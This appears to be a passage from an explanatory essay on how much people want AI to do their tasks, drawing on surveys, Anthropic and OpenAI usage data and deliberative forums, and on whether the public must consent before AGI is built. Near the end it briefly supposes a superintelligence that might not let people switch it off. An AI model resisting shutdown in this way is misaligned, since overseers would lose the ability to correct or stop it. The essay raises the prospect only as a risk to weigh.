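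Respondents who wanted any automation could describe in their own words how the AI should do the task, and they gave 2,156 usable answers. In 66% of these they asked for help or collaboration, in 48% they asked the AI to do the task itself, and in about a quarter they asked for both. They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8% of answers, or about 190.

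That is weak support for the claim that people want to keep the final say, but it probably underestimates how many do. The question didn't mention approval, and people who assume an agent will ask before spending $600 have no reason to say so. People who wanted no AI at all never saw the question, and many of them may have refused because they wanted to decide for themselves. In 2025 a majority of Americans told Pew they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but that could mean anything from approving payments to turning off a website's chatbot.

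Surveys would reveal more if they asked people directly whether they would let an agent spend $20, $200 or $2,000 without asking, and how many requests for approval they would put up with in a day. People who would allow $200 but not $2,000 want control over large decisions. If they want to approve everything but would tolerate only three requests a day, they can't have both, and an agent's designer would need to know which they would give up.

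### Why the headline figures differ

The three surveys seem to disagree about how much people would hand over, but their headline figures count different things. This table uses the share of answers of "a lot" or "the entire amount" for the survey of everyday life:

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 1,500 workers | Computer tasks they do themselves | 46% | Tasks with an average above "moderately" |
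| Friis and Riley | 2,357 adults | Occupations, mostly other people's | 30% with current AI, 58% with better and cheaper AI | Occupations the public supports automating |
| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 AI users | Everyday tasks | 41% | Individual answers |

The survey of everyday life supports four different figures for the share of everyday life that people want to automate, depending on what is counted. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers, at least a lot of it in 41%, and at least a little in 84%. The average answer was above "a moderate amount" in five of the nine areas, or 56%.

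An average rating can also misrepresent what most workers want. Suppose ten workers rate a task, and six answer 4 ("a lot") while four answer 1 ("not at all"). The average is 2.8, so the task counts as one that workers don't want automated, although most of them do. If four workers answer 5 and six answer 2 ("slightly"), the average is 3.2 and the task counts as wanted, although most of them would hand over very little. The share of tasks that count as wanted also depends on where the dividing line is set. When Shao and colleagues sorted tasks to compare them with start-ups, about 56% counted as high in desire, ten percentage points more than in their headline figure.

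The 58% is also a share of occupations, not jobs. Friis and Riley counted biostatisticians and cashiers as one occupation each, although America has far more cashiers. The occupations the public accepted automating could therefore employ well over 58% of workers if they were mostly large, or far fewer if they were mostly small.

The surveys also differed in the AI they described. Workers and AI users both considered an AI that could do the whole task, so their answers are closer to those for the second question about occupations, which described better and cheaper AI, than to those for the first. It is therefore fairer to compare the 46% of workers' own tasks with the 58% of occupations than with the 30%. The Anthropic Public Record's results look more negative, but its questions also covered tasks that people's jobs may not include, while Shao and colleagues asked only about tasks that people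 had done.

People may find it easier to give up someone else's job than their own. Cashiers are among the occupations people would accept automating even before AI can do the work, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. A shopper who approves of an automatic till expects a shorter queue, while the cashier expects to lose her wages. SUFE Academic Newsletter notes that the survey did not ask people whether they would accept automation of their own occupation. Riley thinks people may be less comfortable once automation starts, because they will have more at stake.

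## What people do with AI, and how much their preferences should count

What people say about AI can differ from what they do with it. A man may tell a pollster that he wants to approve everything an AI agent does, then click "allow all" the first morning he uses one. Many economists would trust the click more than the answer because the click was a real choice. But he may have clicked only to stop the agent from interrupting him.

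### What people do with Claude

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a running record of how people use Claude. The company samples conversations, a million of them in one week of November 2025, and has Claude sort each by how the person worked with it. Anthropic defines five types:

| Type | What the user does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth | Automation |
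| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a task with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

The first edition put augmentation at 57% and automation at 43%, as Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) gives slightly lower figures for the same period, probably because it now counts conversations that fit neither group. The series for Claude.ai, the chat service, runs as follows:

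| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – |

The February figure comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. The June 2026 edition, the latest on Anthropic's index page as of mid-November, gives no overall split.

Chat users have consistently split roughly evenly between automation and augmentation. Automation seemed to overtake augmentation in August 2025 and then fall back, but Anthropic had switched to a newer model to classify the August conversations. When Anthropic reclassified them with the previous model, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. The company changed models again for November, when the share fell by the same four points. The changes between editions are therefore too small to show a trend.

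Businesses mostly use Claude through its programming interface (API), which lets them build it into their own software. In August 2025, 77% of that use was automated, and automation was still dominant in November. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the share had since "decreased sharply", but this may not mean businesses were delegating less work to Claude. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become a large part of the traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests. A request from the middle of a job may not look automated, even if the agent did the whole job alone.

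Businesses automate more partly because of how they use the API. When a company connects Claude to its complaints inbox, no one is there to discuss each reply with Claude. One manager may have made the decision to set this up once, but it adds thousands of automated records to the sample.

The categories also don't capture what people do outside the conversation. If a translator pastes in a contract and then spends two hours correcting Claude's version, the index counts the exchange as automation. It may count a student's request for an explanation as learning even if he copies the answer into his essay. People who avoid AI don't appear in the index, so the even split doesn't show that people in general want AI to do half their work.

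In the March edition of Anthropic's report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over whole. Anthropic had previously suggested that people would delegate more as they gained experience. The longer-term users may have been unusual from the start, and anyone who gave up on Claude had dropped out of the comparison. Still, the result is some evidence that not everyone who gets used to AI ends up letting it do everything.

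### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

Economists at OpenAI and several universities studied a much larger group of users in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They had software classify messages from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing", in which the user wants ChatGPT to produce something such as an email or code, and 11% were "expressing", in which the user wants neither. Asking grew faster than doing over the year, but 56% of work messages were doing.

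The split between asking and doing differs from the one between augmentation and automation, though the two are easy to confuse. A woman who asks ChatGPT which of two flats to rent may have handed over the decision, even though she still visits the flats and signs the lease. If she asks it to put her references in alphabetical order, she hands over only work. The first message counts as asking and the second as doing, although most people would think she gave up more in the first. The study also left out business accounts, so it provides little evidence of how far companies automate.

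### What people say they want when nobody gives them a list

Usage data can't show what people would like AI to do for them if it could. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then followed up on their answers. Claude then assigned each person one main hope:

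| Main hope | Share |
|---|---|
| Doing better work by handing over the routine parts | 18.8% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% |
| Free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% |
| Building a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

Many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. Someone who wants her email automated may therefore care little about email itself, and would be disappointed if her employer filled the time she saved with more work.

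People's most common worry was that AI would be unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and a loss of human autonomy (22%). The last group included people who feared that AI would make decisions without oversight, or that someone would force them to use it. Some (16%) worried about losing their ability to think. The same person often had both hopes and fears. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

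The respondents were active users of the product, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic acknowledges that both may have made the answers more positive. Respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise AI to an AI, particularly one made by the company conducting the interviews.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed free-text answers that other researchers had collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The respondents were asked how a chatbot should behave, so their answers don't show which tasks they would give it. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the chatbot to voice unpopular views. People were also divided on whether it should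 seem human and how strict its safety rules should be.

Classifying such answers takes judgement, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect). Other coders could therefore have produced a figure noticeably different from 49%. The finding that people want different things from a chatbot doesn't depend on the exact percentage, and it is a problem for any company that trains one model to suit everyone.

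In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,100 American adults what they would tell the leaders of AI companies. They wanted AI to be useful, optional and under human control. One man wanted to choose when it should "suggest vs. act", which would let him delegate some tasks and keep others. The participants had chosen to talk to an AI interviewer, so they probably liked AI more than most Americans do.

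In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that Anthropic (2026) published in June, what people said they wanted from AI was fairly consistent with how they used it. When asked what they hoped an AI-shaped economy would look like in ten years, over half described working with AI in jobs that still mattered, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts. Many people therefore want both automation and augmentation, for different tasks. The users who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but people who feared for their jobs may have been less willing to delegate in the first place. The sample was also only 12% women, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics.

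### Why use is not consent

A person may use AI every day because her employer requires it, even if she doesn't want the role it has in her life. Usage data doesn't distinguish employees who use AI because they fear for their jobs from those who love the software. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Five of the companies had pushed out staff who refused to adopt AI tools, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. At one company, expert reviewers resisted an automated approval process, and managers considered offering them gift cards to comply. The companies were not a representative sample, so the interviews don't show how common such pressure is.

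The design of a product also affects how much people delegate. In its June edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and office products. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, people writing a blog post typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat, but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code. A smaller gap remained when the same class of model did the work.

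The design may not explain the whole gap, because people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code. But few people decide in advance how many times they want to revise a blog post. If a company made its agent ask fewer questions, its users would probably delegate more, and the company could then cite their behaviour as evidence that they wanted to delegate.

Free choices can add up to a result that few people wanted. Suppose a hundred people apply for ten jobs. Anyone who has AI write a better letter improves her chances, so eventually everyone does it. The average chance is still one in ten, and employers have learned less about the applicants. Every applicant chose to use AI, yet most might have preferred that nobody did. A freelance programmer in France described something similar to Anthropic's interviewer: AI had made him faster, but he worked as much as before and had to work faster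 just to keep up.

Social media provides good evidence of such a trap. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. They wanted $59 on average if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Someone who looked only at their usage would have concluded that they were glad TikTok existed.

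A person's use of AI is better evidence of consent when they could easily stop, understand what the AI does and aren't under pressure from other users. The retired woman who has an agent deal with her insurer meets these conditions fairly well, because she could go back to the telephone, but a copywriter whose rivals all use AI does not.

### What surveys can show

Surveys, like behaviour, can be a poor guide to what people want, because people often form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act, which didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion. Many had probably guessed what such a law would do and given their honest view of that.

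Someone who has never thought about superintelligence may do the same, and their answer then depends heavily on what the question brings to mind. The free-text answers about chatbots averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences. What people bring up unprompted can be very different from what they endorse when asked. About 7% of the people in Anthropic's interviews and 20% of those in YouGov's raised existential risk, while nearly three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that a threat to human survival concerned them. The groups differ, but it is also easier to agree that extinction is concerning than to bring it up. Open questions are therefore better for learning what occupies people, and closed questions for learning what they would accept.

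Poll answers can depend on how a question is worded. In 1940, 62% of Americans said the government should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them. The two policies are the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Fewer people might therefore support "prohibiting" superintelligence than would oppose "allowing" it. Respondents can also seem to agree while understanding a word such as "accessible" differently. In a project that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite, Nigerians took accessible AI in education to mean good output, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean AI that adapts to each person. "AGI" is a worse term to use because many respondents don't attach any meaning to it.

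The order of questions in a poll can change the answers. In 1948, 36% of Americans said the United States should let in communist reporters. The share was 73% when pollsters asked beforehand whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, because people wanted to treat both countries equally. A poll that asks about cures for cancer before AGI may likewise find more support for AGI than one that starts with unemployment.

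A survey's sponsor can influence its results even when the order of questions is randomised. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence and Anthropic sells AI, and each decides what to ask and which results to put first. The problem is more serious for usage data. Another pollster can repeat the institute's survey, but only Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, so outsiders have to rely on its classifications.

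The hardest problem is that nobody has lived with AGI, and people often misjudge changes they haven't experienced. Before Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter the city in 2006, only about a third of residents supported the idea. Traffic fell by about a fifth during the trial, and a narrow majority then voted to keep the charge. Several years later, about 70% supported it. The early polls accurately measured opinion at the time, but they were a poor guide to how people would feel once they lived with the charge. People could likewise end up liking AGI more than they expect, or they could like it less.

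Surveys are more reliable when they ask about something people know. A payroll clerk can say whether she wants to stop correcting errors herself, because she does it every week. She can also say what she values, such as having a person to appeal to, without knowing how AI works. To answer a poll on whether AGI should exist, she has to combine those values with predictions that experts disagree about.

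### Informing people before asking them

Deliberative polling tries to find out what people would think if they had time and good information. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed it in 1988. Organisers recruit a group that resembles the public and give it a questionnaire. The participants read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they answer the same questionnaire again, which shows how their views have shifted.

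Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran such a forum on chatbots in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effects. They accepted chatbots that behave like people or remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about it. In late 2025 the lab and several technology companies asked people in the United States and India about AI agents. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but warier of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to risky uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before acting.

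That resembles the bounded autonomy Wheeler and colleagues described. In their survey, fewer than a tenth of answers mentioned approval, but nobody had raised the subject with respondents. Discussion can let people consider safeguards they would have wanted but hadn't thought of.

Informed groups can also weigh trade-offs that polls usually leave out. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day citizens' juries in Britain, with 36 members in all. The jurors considered whether they would prefer a very accurate AI that couldn't explain its decisions or a less accurate one that could. Most favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but explanations mattered more to them in hiring and criminal justice. Their reasons depended on what someone could do with an explanation. A rejected applicant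 can use one to improve or complain, while a patient having a stroke mainly needs the right treatment.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, reaches more countries but involves less discussion. In each round of its Global Dialogues, about a thousand people from around the world answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers, which helps identify statements that people in very different countries accept. Participants don't spend days with experts, so changes between rounds reflect shifts in public opinion rather than the effect of learning from experts. The project has found that people tend to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them, so they may be happy to use a product without wanting its maker to decide what comes next.

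Whoever organises a deliberation still influences it. Organisers choose the experts and write the briefing, and companies that sell agents helped to run the Stanford forums. A forum on agents might also ask only about the rules, on the assumption that companies will build agents. And people who will give up a weekend to discuss AI may differ from those who won't. These exercises are good evidence of what informed people might accept, but five hundred participants can't consent for everyone else.

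### Who should decide

The Statement on Superintelligence would require "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence. The argument for such a requirement, which applies to AGI too, can be put like this:

1. AGI would change the work, income and safety of people who never chose to use it.
2. People should have a say over changes this large if they can't escape them.
3. Being free to buy a product or not gives them no such say.
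4. So companies shouldn't build AGI unless the public agrees through institutions it controls.

The third premise is strong. A taxi driver who refuses to use AI can still lose his income to a driverless car, and he can't opt out of a war that autonomous weapons start. One woman told YouGov that she didn't want Musk or Altman to determine how her life should be, but her choice of chatbot wouldn't affect whether they do.

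The second premise is easier to attack, because it seems to imply that many past technologies were introduced wrongly. Nobody held a vote on the car or the internet, and both changed the lives of people who didn't want them. Governments introduced licences, speed limits and seat belt laws after people had seen the effects of cars. Supporters of prior consent reply that regulating afterwards works only if people can still correct the mistake. Even the car is a doubtful example, since cities built around it are hard to rebuild. Ordinary laws might be enough if AGI would arrive slowly and leave governments in control, but voters would have to decide beforehand if it could escape control or make them powerless.

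**Preferences adapt.** A different reply is that today's opinions are a bad reason to stop something people will later value. In 1969, most Americans told a Harris poll that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was against God's will. In 1978, weeks after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, 60% told Gallup they approved of it. If the public had been able to veto IVF in 1969, millions of people might never have been born.

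But people can also adapt to things that are bad for them. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who has lost any chance of a job may come to say that she never wanted one. Her approval would be more convincing if she knew what the alternative was like and could still choose it. Stockholm's drivers experienced life both with and without the congestion charge before the city decided whether to keep it, because the charge stopped for a year after the trial. People born after full automation would have no experience of life before it.

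Even if people would come to accept a world with AGI, that is also no reason to prefer it, since they might equally come to accept a world without it. It is a reason to try changes on a small scale first, where people can compare them and go back. A town could test AI tutors for two years, but nobody can test a superintelligence that way if it might not let people switch it off.

Even a well-informed majority may have no right to decide some things. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. On that view, the public's dislike of AI clergy doesn't justify stopping a man from praying with a chatbot, and a widower doesn't need anyone's permission to talk to a program at night. A woman who enjoys planning her holidays shouldn't have to give that up because most people would let AI plan theirs.

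Mill's principle is a much stronger defense of a person's choice to use AI than of a company's choice to build AGI. The widower's conversations affect mainly him, whereas AGI could put other people out of work or kill them. Many cases are in between. A student who uses AI for his essays harms mostly himself, until his classmates have to do the same to keep up. A hospital's choice of AI for triage affects every patient, and because patients share one queue, they can't each decide whether AI is used. In such cases, someone has to make a rule for the group, and the people it covers have a claim to help make it.

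It is also unclear which public would have to agree. An American vote could delay AGI for a Kenyan who wants the cures it might bring, or expose her to dangers she had no chance to reject. The surveys suggest that Americans and Kenyans might vote differently, and no institution exists where both could vote on the question.

A vote in favour of AGI wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose 60% of Americans approved a system that its own developers thought had a 5% chance of killing everyone. The other 40% would bear that risk too, along with billions of people abroad who had no vote. If a majority may not stop a man from praying with a chatbot, because that choice is his, it is hard to see how a majority could accept a risk of death on everyone else's behalf.
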